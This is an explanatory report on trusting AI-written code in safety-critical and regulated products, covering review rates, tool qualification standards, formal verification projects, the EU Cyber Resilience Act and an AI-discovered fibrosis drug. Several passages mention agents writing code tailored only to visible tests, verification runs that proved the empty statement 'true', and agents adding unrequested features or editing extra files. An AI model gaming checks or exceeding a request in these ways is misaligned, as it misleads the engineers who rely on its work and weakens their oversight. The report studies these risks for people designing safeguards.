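Much of the case for trusting AI-generated code assumes that a person reads it, which is becoming harder as the volume grows. The ETH Zurich paper cites Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code, and a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day at work.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. AI tools were the only reviewers for 58.8% of those with a recorded review, so a person had reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests, according to the records.

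This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular, because in projects with contributions from both agents and humans, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The comments differed more than the review rates. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% on human work. A developer may also have read an agent's code before submitting it, even if no review was recorded. Review doesn't guarantee that flawed code is rejected, either. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted many flawed contributions among 675 that dealt with security.

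Some developers have stopped reading the code their AI agents write. Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known book on readable code, said in July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code" his agents wrote and to rely instead on many kinds of automated test. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes him and notes that he later retreated from using this test harness. Seemann is still sympathetic to the idea, since human reviewers have always missed bugs and an automated process only needs to do better than they do. That standard is reasonable, but meeting it depends on the tests covering the right things. If every test supplies the weight in kilograms, for example, the tests could miss a problem that a reviewer would find by asking about the touchscreen.

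Engineers in safety-critical work seem more cautious. For two weeks, nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant built by Zinovyeva and colleagues. Only one said that its code always followed the company's rules, while five said that it did most of the time. The developers most often named the code-checking tool as the one they used most, and they also ran it on code that people had written. Nine volunteers are too few to represent the industry.

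### Failures in production

There is some evidence of harm from AI-generated code in ordinary software. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written programs that stored access keys unprotected or had broken login checks, and attackers exploited some of these flaws. The reverted changes in Kraishan's study are weaker evidence, because a project may revert a change before it affects anyone.

None of the studies discussed here traces an accident in a safety-critical system to AI-written code. But they didn't search accident records, and an investigator may be unable to tell whether AI wrote a faulty line, so the lack of such a case in these studies is weak evidence that no such accident has happened.

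Human-written code has caused serious failures. Seemann mentions the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses because its software mishandled the timing of events. He also mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that was lost because one program supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. The loss wasted $327.6 million.

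## Code for aircraft, cars and medical devices

Engineers had to decide how far to trust machine-written code long before language models existed. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. Code generators work one step earlier, turning an engineer's diagram of a control system into source code.

Safety engineers either check a tool's output as thoroughly as if a person had written it, or show that the tool is reliable enough to skip some of those checks. They call the second option tool qualification. Aircraft companies rarely qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway. The maker of SCADE KCG, a commercial code generator, qualified it for the most critical aircraft software, so its customers can skip much of the review of the generated code.

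### Aircraft

Companies normally show that aircraft software is safe by following DO-178C, a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. It has five software levels, ranging from Level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. At higher levels, developers must meet more objectives, and someone other than the author must check more of them.

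Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, writes that Level A requires developers to trace every requirement to the source code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works. This matters for coding agents, which often add things nobody asked for. If an agent adds an extra limit to a function, the developer must either write a requirement for it or delete it, even if the limit is a good idea.

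Under DO-178C, a company has to qualify a tool only if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The amount of work then depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets:

- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool automates a check, and the company also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing some other work. A program that proves properties of code would qualify if the company ran fewer tests because of it.
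- **Criterion 3.** The tool could at worst fail to detect an error. An example is a program that measures how much of the code the tests have run.

The table combines the criteria with the software levels. TQL stands for tool qualification level, and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
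| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major, with possible injuries and more work for the crew | 62 | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor, with a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work required at each qualification level. At TQL-1, the toolmaker must develop the tool about as rigorously as Level A software, with detailed requirements and tests that exercise all of its source code. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to state what the tool should do and show that it does so in the user's own setting. Code generators face stricter requirements because their errors go directly into the aircraft's software. An error in a checking tool does harm only if the software also contains an error that the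 tool should have caught.

Zietsman explains that a company can reuse a tool's qualification without further work if the tool, its settings and its surroundings all stay the same. If only the surroundings change, the company must show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool changes, the company must analyse what the change affects and repeat that part of the qualification.

### Cars

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. The grade depends on how badly people could get hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For tools, a company works out a tool confidence level (TCL) in two steps.

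The company first rates the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce nor miss an error in the safety-related parts of the car, and TI2 otherwise. The company then rates its confidence that it would prevent or catch a bad output as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (anything lower).

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
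| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other two levels, the company can rely on earlier use of the tool, assess how the toolmaker developed it, validate it by testing, or use a tool developed under a safety standard. ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods more strongly for the most serious hazards.

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that limits a car's braking force. The agent could introduce an error, so its impact is TI2. If an engineer reviews every line and a separate team tests every requirement, the company can argue for TD1, which makes the agent TCL1. If the company drops the review and has the same agent write the tests, the rating will probably be TD3, which makes the agent TCL3. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the company reviews and tests the code.

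TD1 is harder to justify if the company uses a second model as the checker, because the two models may miss the same errors.

### The pump function under IEC 62304

Under IEC 62304, the main standard for medical-device software, the manufacturer assigns software to one of three classes based on the harm it could contribute to after allowing for protections outside it, such as a mechanical valve. Software is in Class A if it can't lead to an unacceptable risk, Class B if it could lead to a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could lead to death or serious injury. An overdose from an infusion pump can kill, so the software that sets the infusion rate is normally in Class C, which requires the most work.

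| Step | What the manufacturer does for the dose function | An error it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States the formula, the units and the permitted ranges | Nobody has decided which unit the weight is in |
| Architecture | Defines what the touchscreen passes to the function | The screen sends pounds and the function expects kilograms |
| Detailed design | Sets number formats, rounding and the response to bad values | A concentration of zero makes the function divide by zero |
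| Unit verification | Reviews the code and tests it alone, including at the limits | The factor of 60 is missing |
| Integration testing | Runs the function with the real touchscreen software | The rate is 28.9 instead of 13.1 |
| System testing | Tests the whole pump against its requirements | The motor delivers a different rate from the one on the screen |

The tests at the limits can find mistakes that an ordinary example misses. Suppose the pump's small processor stores whole numbers no larger than 32,767. For a dose of 5 and a weight of 70 kilograms, the function first calculates 5 × 70 × 60 = 21,000, which fits. For a dose of 8, the result is 33,600, which doesn't fit, and the processor would typically store a negative number instead. An agent that tested its code only on the first prescription would miss this error.

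When the manufacturer copies the function into the second pump, it can keep the unit test results if the code, compiler and processor are unchanged. It has to repeat the integration test because the touchscreen is new.

IEC 62304 also has a category for "software of unknown provenance", which includes previously developed software without adequate records of its development. Losing the record of the agent's session probably doesn't put the dose function in this category, as long as the manufacturer kept its own requirements, reviews and test results. If the manufacturer kept none of these, it would have to treat the function much like a library it had downloaded from the internet.

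IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, has no equivalent of aviation's tool qualification levels. Manufacturers must plan which tools they will use and track their versions, but most of the evidence of safety comes from checking the software itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard, and the agency's 2023 guidance bases the amount of software documentation on what a failure could do to the patient. Under that guidance, a dose function written by an AI agent would need the fuller set of documents.

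### Why a language model is hard to qualify

A language model can give different answers to the same request, because it normally picks each token partly at random. Zietsman points out that this undermines the usual way of testing, which is to repeat an input and expect the same output. Companies also replace their models every few months, and under DO-330 each new version would require another analysis of what had changed. ISO 26262 offers the option of relying on a record of earlier use, but this helps little when the record belongs to an older model.

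A determined company could deal with much of this by running a model with public parameters on its own computers, never updating it, and making it always choose the most likely token. The tool would then be fairly repeatable, but it would fall further behind newer models each month.

The lack of a complete specification is a deeper problem. A programming language's definition determines what each program means, so a tester can tell whether a compiler has translated it correctly. No similar document determines the right program for every request in English. A tester can give a model thousands of requests and report a success rate, but qualification at TQL-1 requires showing that the tool meets its requirements and that its code traces back to them. Nobody can trace any of a model's billions of parameters to a requirement. A report for EASA, which Zietsman quotes, describes the link between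 requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic".

The code a model writes has none of these problems. Once the agent has finished, the dose function is fixed text and always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can trace it to a requirement, review it and test it. Certification therefore relies on checking the code, as it already does with unqualified compilers.

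Both aviation agencies already take this approach to generated code. In the FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D and its EASA counterpart, they accept DO-178C and DO-330 together, and these standards apply to any code generator. Their newer work on AI mostly covers AI that operates inside the product. In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aviation. According to Zietsman, EASA has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI, and a European standards body was aiming to finish ED-324, a standard for AI in aviation, in December 2026. The FDA lets manufacturers agree in advance on how an AI function in a device may change after approval. An ordinary function that an agent wrote contains no AI, so the older software rules apply to it in full.

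### Automotive experiments

Researchers have started to build these checks into code generation for cars. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a small model write the main function of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Every attempt had to compile, follow coding rules and pass unit tests. When an attempt failed, the model received the errors and tried again. Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model couldn't write code that only suited those tests.

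In three separate runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass, about half of them at the unit-test stage. The three finished functions then controlled a simulated car following another that behaved unpredictably. They mostly kept the car 8 to 12 metres behind and never braked harder than the limit of 5 metres per second squared.

This is weak evidence about today's models, because the model in the study is old and had only 7 billion parameters. The functions have also been tested only in a simulator. But the experiment shows how much depends on the requirements. Kirchner and Knoll chose 10 metres as the normal following distance, but the ISO standard they used also requires a minimum gap in time. If that gap is 0.8 seconds, 10 metres is enough at 45 km/h, but a car at 108 km/h needs 24 metres. A function that kept 10 metres on a motorway would match the chosen distance and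 still be dangerous, and the tests would reveal this only if they included motorway speeds.

Zinovyeva and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, whose comparison of AI and human code appears in the previous section, paired more than 6,000 functions from production software with the full text of their requirements and, where available, diagrams of their behaviour. They also gave developers a separate checking tool that works on any code, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". This fits ISO 26262, in which the case for leaving a tool unqualified rests on the checks around it.

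Six of the eight developers who answered the question preferred the faster setup, which mostly replied in 15 to 29 seconds, over one that took about a minute and a half. Speed matters for safety because people may skip a slow check. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend that companies require human approval and record the prompts, the model's identity and the results of the checks.

The paper cites two earlier results that support automatic checks. Pavel and colleagues (2025) found that versions of GPT-4 often broke the language's syntax or conflicted with the car software's existing interfaces. LLM4PLC, a 2024 system for industrial controllers, combined extra training with repeated checking and raised the rate of successful code generation from 47% to 72%.

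Neither of the two main studies put its code through an ISO 26262 assessment. A car company would need to show that the code works and that it meets real requirements, and neither study showed both.

### Proof as a check on the output

Tests can only cover some of the possible inputs. If the dose function's three inputs can each take 1,000 values, there are a billion combinations. Formal verification covers all of them at once. An engineer writes a specification in precise logic, a person or an AI system writes a proof that the code meets it, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

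Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are especially well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model can try again. He would rather have an AI system prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

This also changes which tool the company has to trust. A language model that wrote unverified Level A aircraft software would need qualification at TQL-1. A proof tool whose results replaced some of the tests would meet criterion 2 and need only TQL-4. The proof tool would also be much easier to qualify, because a proof checker is small, gives the same answer every time and has an exact definition of what it should accept.

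Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that uses proofs in this way. An AI model writes a program in Java. Other software translates the program into three mathematical models, and a different verification tool checks each one. If a tool finds a problem, FORGE turns the result into an instruction for the AI model, which corrects the Java, so the developer never has to read the mathematics.

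FORGE was tried on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that looks for gas leaks. The controllers had 23 to 81 requirements and 221 to 618 lines of code.

| Experiment | Feedback to the model | Runs that passed every verification tool |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | None | 0 of 30 |
| Repeated attempts, partial feedback | Results of compiling and translating the code | 0 of 15 |
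| Repeated attempts, full feedback | The same, plus results from the verification tools | 15 of 15 |

The successful runs took two or three rounds. The middle row is the most informative because it shows that repeated attempts weren't enough without the verification results. All ten single attempts at the gas-leak robot failed to compile, so they provide little evidence about proofs. The three tools also found different faults. In one case, a controller could enter a final state in which no operation was possible. Two tools accepted this, and the third rejected it.

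The three programs were all robot controllers written by one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Wei and colleagues note that FORGE's proofs apply to the mathematical models, and that nobody has yet shown that the translation always preserves the meaning of the Java. They describe the results as evidence for an engineer to review, and they expect the translation software to need qualification before a company could rely on it for certification. They had Claude write Java partly so that developers could read the final code. A generator that produced the code from a diagram would itself have needed qualification.

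### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Cost used to be the main objection to formal verification. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the effort at about 27 person-years.

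Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs and watch for a crash. A fuzz test can run for months and still miss an input that triggers a bug. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they hold even if the compiler is faulty. Claude patched some of the bugs it found before completing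 the proofs, and in those cases the proof applies to the patched version.

The figures in the title of Smith's (2026) *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* work out to roughly 1.5 million lines of proof per library. No person could read that much, and nobody needs to, because the proof checker has checked the proofs.

The comparison with seL4 shows that proofs now take far less work to produce, but the two projects proved very different things. The original seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. The proofs for the 123 libraries only rule out certain failures in particular test programs. A dose function that always returned zero would never crash and could pass such a proof. Work on the seL4 proofs has also continued for years. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains them, finished the confidentiality proof for one family of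 Arm processors only in August 2026, two years after proving that the kernel works correctly on them.

The new proofs also assume a simplified computer. They treat each program as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they use a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

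In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google DeepMind project that covered more than crashes, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. They showed, for example, that somebody who steals a user's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

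Chaudhuri and colleagues' AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the checker can't confirm. Together, these are about three times as long as seL4's C code. A mistake in them could make the proof meaningless, and people still have to check for mistakes themselves.

### Proofs and incomplete specifications

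A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. An engineer could write at least four specifications for the dose function, each stronger than the one before.

| Specification | A dangerous function that would still pass |
|---|---|
| The function never crashes | One that always returns zero |
| The rate is never negative | One that leaves out the factor of 60 |
| The rate equals dose × weight × 60 ÷ (concentration × 1,000) | One that receives the weight in pounds |
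| The same, and every part of the software must pass the weight in kilograms | One that receives a weight the nurse has mistyped |

Even a system built for verification can start with an empty specification, one that places no requirements on the code. Early versions of FORGE sometimes gave the verification tools the statement "true" to prove, and the proof succeeded immediately. Wei and colleagues had to strengthen the statements and add a separate check for empty ones.

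The software that a verified program runs on can also contain faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes an example. The program was a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and random testing exposed a memory error in the software it ran on.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and name the properties they have proved. He also thinks test failures are easier for people to assess. A bug report gives a concrete example to try, whereas a claim about every possible input can be wrong because of a mistake in a definition that few people have read.

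Critics can go further and argue that formal verification just moves the risk from the code to the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026) accept part of this, although their company sells verification. They write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions.

Some of the risk moves to the specification, but much of it disappears. Once somebody has proved the formula, the function can't contain a missing factor of 60 or an overflow at a dose of 8, whichever model wrote it. The specification is only a few lines long, and a nurse or pharmacist can help check it. Tests and code reviews depend on the same assumptions about units as the specification does. This argument is less convincing for a large program such as Signal's, which has 26,000 trusted lines, though checking those lines is still easier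 than checking every possible run of the program.

The objection is strongest when a company uses a proof as a reason to drop other checks. A proof of the formula could justify testing the function in isolation with fewer prescriptions, but not skipping the integration test with the touchscreen, because the proof assumes that the weight arrives in kilograms. DO-178C's criterion 2 helps because it requires the company to identify the work it wants to drop and qualify the tool for that purpose.

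The manufacturer can also extend the specification to cover the point where weights pass from the touchscreen software to the dose function. Some programming languages let developers attach a unit to each number. If the touchscreen software labels its weights as pounds, the dose function won't accept them until somebody adds a conversion, so the manufacturer will find the error before the pump reaches a hospital. This doesn't help if the nurse reads a weight in pounds from a chart and types it into a field marked "kg". For that case, the pump needs a warning for unusual weights or rates, and the manufacturer has to test the warning with nurses.

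## Cybersecurity duties on the finished product

The standards for aircraft, cars and medical devices each apply to one industry. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, covers most other products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, such as phone apps, doorbells and factory controllers. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* defines as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer has these duties whether an employee, a contractor or a coding agent wrote the software.

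The main duties start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain attacks and incidents since 11 September 2026. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how it reads the Act. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) notes that national authorities are expected to rely on it.

### Which products the Act covers

The infusion pump is outside the CRA because the EU's medical-device law already applies to it. The Act also excludes cars, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products made only for defence, most of which have their own rules. But a company that sells the pump manufacturer a general operating system still has duties under the CRA, because the Act treats software components sold separately as products.

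Suppose the manufacturer also makes a version of the pump for vets. Medical-device law covers only devices for people, so this pump falls under the CRA. It uses the same dose function and receives each animal's weight over the clinic's network.

Whether the Act covers the coding agent depends on where it runs. According to guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin, software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" isn't a product for that reason alone, so the Act normally doesn't cover an agent that the engineer uses through a website. Addleshaw Goddard says the Act does cover software that people install on their own computers, including browser extensions. The maker of an installed agent must protect it against attack, for example by preventing anyone from using it to read the engineer's files. This duty applies to weaknesses in the agent, not in the functions it writes.

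### From risk assessment to sale

The manufacturer starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment, which must consider how, where and for how long people will use the product, and what an attack could do to users' health and safety. For the veterinary pump, an obvious risk is that somebody on the clinic's network changes a dog's recorded weight before the pump calculates the dose.

The manufacturer then has to reduce the risks to a level appropriate for the product. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains that cost or a company's own tolerance for risk can't justify stopping short of that level. Telling customers to use the pump only on trusted networks wouldn't replace a check on who is sending the weights.

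The requirements in the annex on cyberresilienceact.eu include a secure default configuration and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale. It is harder for AI-generated code to meet this standard than to work correctly, since the agents that Wu and colleagues tested usually wrote code that worked but was insecure. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), when a flaw turns up just before release, the guidance lets the manufacturer weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, provided it bases the decision on risk.

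Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free open-source ones. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) describes this as working out what the product needs from a component and checking that the component provides it. If the pump relies on a library to encrypt its messages, the manufacturer might read the library's security documentation and run its own tests. If the manufacturer later finds a vulnerability in the library, it must fix the problem in the pump, tell whoever maintains the library and share any fix it has written.

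The manufacturer also has to draw up a software bill of materials, a formal list of the components in the product's software and how they relate to each other. When somebody discloses a flaw in a library, the manufacturer can use the list to find out which of its products contain it. (The Act's definition doesn't ask who or what wrote each component, which limits the list's use for tracing AI-generated code.)

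Coding agents make the list more useful but harder to trust. Bristows' *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* points out that an agent given a broad request is likely to add libraries, and that a product is unlikely to comply if nobody examines them. Kemper, in *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, thinks the list could help against malicious packages registered under names that models invent. But if software generates the list automatically, a malicious package would appear in it like any other, so somebody still has to check that each package is genuine.

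Before sale, the manufacturer completes the technical documentation, carries out a conformity assessment and adds the CE mark. Most manufacturers can assess their own products, but the rules are stricter for products that the Act classes as important or critical, such as those that protect other systems from intruders. Products that follow an official EU standard will eventually be legally presumed to comply, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reported that no such standard was yet in place.

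### Updates and the reporting clock

After the sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. A pump that clinics will probably use for ten years needs longer support. The model that wrote the dose function may become unavailable long before that support ends, so the manufacturer needs staff or tools that can repair the function without it.

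A product becomes legally new after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The amount of code doesn't matter. Schutzwerk's example is a feature that keeps users logged in, which may need only a few lines but can expose login data to theft. An ordinary security update usually doesn't count. Bristows notes that coding agents sometimes edit more files than the user expected, so a manufacturer that asks for a small fix has to check what else the agent changed.

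Unlike the AI Act, the CRA doesn't exempt designs that were on the market before its deadline. It applies to each pump individually, so one sold in 2028 must comply even if its design dates from 2025. Pumps sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

The reporting duties also cover those older pumps and continue after the support period ends. Manufacturers report through a single online platform to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

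| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

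The clock starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain. If that happens at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. News of a flaw in one of the pump's libraries starts the clock only if the vulnerable code is in the pump, attackers can reach it, and somebody is exploiting it there.

### Is generated code the manufacturer's own work?

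The Act has different rules for software that a manufacturer develops itself and components it gets from third parties. Code from an AI service doesn't clearly belong to either category.

The guidance on source code gives some support for calling AI-generated code a third-party component. In one of the draft's examples, company A licenses source code to company B, which adapts and compiles it. Company A is responsible for the code it supplied, and company B for its own changes. Lewis Silkin reports that the final guidance also covers commercially licensed source code. An AI company also sends source code to paying customers, so on a literal reading the company could be the manufacturer of every function its agent writes.

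That reading goes too far, because a manufacturer markets a product under its own name, and nobody markets the dose function under the agent's name. Under the draft, unfinished code shared during development isn't on the market, and much of what an agent produces is code of that kind.

The stronger case is for treating the function as the pump manufacturer's own work. According to the draft, manufacturers must check third-party components from the outside because they can't redesign them, but the pump engineer can rewrite the dose function and has already renamed two of its variables.

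The rules on remote data processing support the same conclusion. Remote software is part of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and it was developed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility. Under the draft, software developed "under the manufacturer's responsibility" covers software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and that the manufacturer owns. An AI-written function that follows the engineer's instructions seems similar, if the AI service's terms give customers ownership of the output. This is only an analogy, because the dose function runs inside the pump rather than remotely.

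Under the same rules, the agent isn't part of the pump, because the pump works without it. The answer would change if the pump sent each weight to a server that calculated the dose. If the manufacturer had developed the server's software, that software would be part of the product, even if it ran on rented computers. If the pump used another company's standard AI service, the manufacturer would have to assess that service much as it would a third-party component.

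| | If the function is the manufacturer's own work | If it is a third-party component |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Build the security requirements into the function | Use due diligence to check that the function is secure enough |
| List of components | No separate entry for the function | An entry for the function |
| After finding a vulnerability | Fix it | Fix it and tell the maintainer, if there is one |

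The manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole pump under either reading. The main danger of the third-party reading is that a manufacturer might accept the AI company's general security documents as due diligence. Those documents can't show whether this particular function is secure, so the manufacturer would still have to review and test it. Any existing library that the agent adds is a third-party component under either reading.

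The guidance doesn't appear to settle the question. The draft's sections on source code, components and remote processing don't mention AI-generated code, and neither do the summaries of the final version by Lewis Silkin, Addleshaw Goddard and Schutzwerk. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Commission may publish further guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. Until then, a manufacturer would be wise to treat generated code as its own, since that reading is better and more demanding.

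### The case for a product duty and its limits

The CRA places the duty to fix code on the company that chose to sell the product, so nobody has to establish who wrote a line before deciding who must fix it. This helps when people and agents edit the same files. The company can also test the product, update it and, if necessary, recall it. Its duty lasts for years after the sale, whereas an evaluation of the model may be out of date within months.

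Kemper doubts the Act will prevent much insecure code from reaching customers. Most manufacturers assess their own products, so a manufacturer that lets an agent write its software could also have the agent write the risk assessment and technical documentation. These documents might look convincing until an attack succeeds. She therefore expects compensation claims to be the main remedy. Bristows is more optimistic about companies whose developers review what the agent writes, and thinks a human and an AI tool working together may produce more secure code than either alone.

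Kemper is right that the checks before sale are weak for most products. The reporting duties help somewhat, because the authorities can learn of a problem without waiting for a lawsuit. The authorities can also demand a manufacturer's documentation at any time. But a manufacturer only has to report a vulnerability once somebody is exploiting it, which is too late to protect the first victims.

The Act also does little to inform the model's developer of flaws in generated code. Even if that code counted as a third-party component, the duty to report flaws to the maintainer would probably not apply. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the final guidance waives this duty when the component is no longer maintained or the manufacturer no longer depends on the original maintainer for fixes. The AI company never maintained the dose function. Reports to ENISA must describe the vulnerability and the fix,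 but they need not name the model that wrote the code.

Kordonsky and colleagues found that models tend to repeat the same weaknesses. If 50 manufacturers find the same flaw in code from one model, each may fix its own product without telling the model's developer or the other customers. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists public warnings about a model's typical flaws, ways to trace the affected code and coordinated repairs as open research problems. Contracts might partly fill this gap. DLA Piper (2026) expects customers to hold online software services to standards like the CRA's even where the Act doesn't apply, and a large customer could ask for such warnings.

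For safety-critical products, the CRA's more basic limitation is that it covers only security. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A dose function that omits the factor of 60 could kill a dog without any attacker, so other product law has to cover that mistake.

The pounds error could get through even a careful CRA assessment. The draft guidance lets a manufacturer use one risk assessment for several similar products if the differences between them don't affect cybersecurity. A second veterinary pump with a touchscreen that shows pounds could share the first pump's assessment, and nobody would have to check which unit of weight the dose function expects. But if an attacker could change the unit of weight through the clinic's network, the same error would become a vulnerability that the manufacturer would have to fix.

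## Designs for drugs, DNA and buildings

AI systems also produce designs for physical things, such as drug molecules, DNA sequences and parts of buildings. All three had gates before generative AI arrived, meaning points where somebody examines a design, or the thing made from it, and can stop it from going further. These reviewers mostly don't need to know whether an AI system was involved.

### Drugs

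In the United States, a company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA results from laboratory and animal studies. Human trials then usually have three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. In phase 2, they look for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients, and in phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

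The success rate for drugs in clinical trials is about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25% to 30% in phase 3, according to FDA figures quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. At those rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

A molecule found with AI has to pass the same trials. One example is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the drug's phase 2a trial. The developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose a target protein, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to candidate drug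 in about 18 months, then tested the drug on 78 healthy volunteers.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase 2a trial. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The main measure was how many patients had at least one adverse event, which was 12 of 17 on the placebo, 13 of 18 on the lowest dose and 15 of 18 on each of the other two schedules. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

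The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging, but chance could still explain it, since a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% interval from about −10 to 250. A larger trial should help settle this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase 3 in July, and Drug Target Review reports that 320 patients in China will receive either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks.

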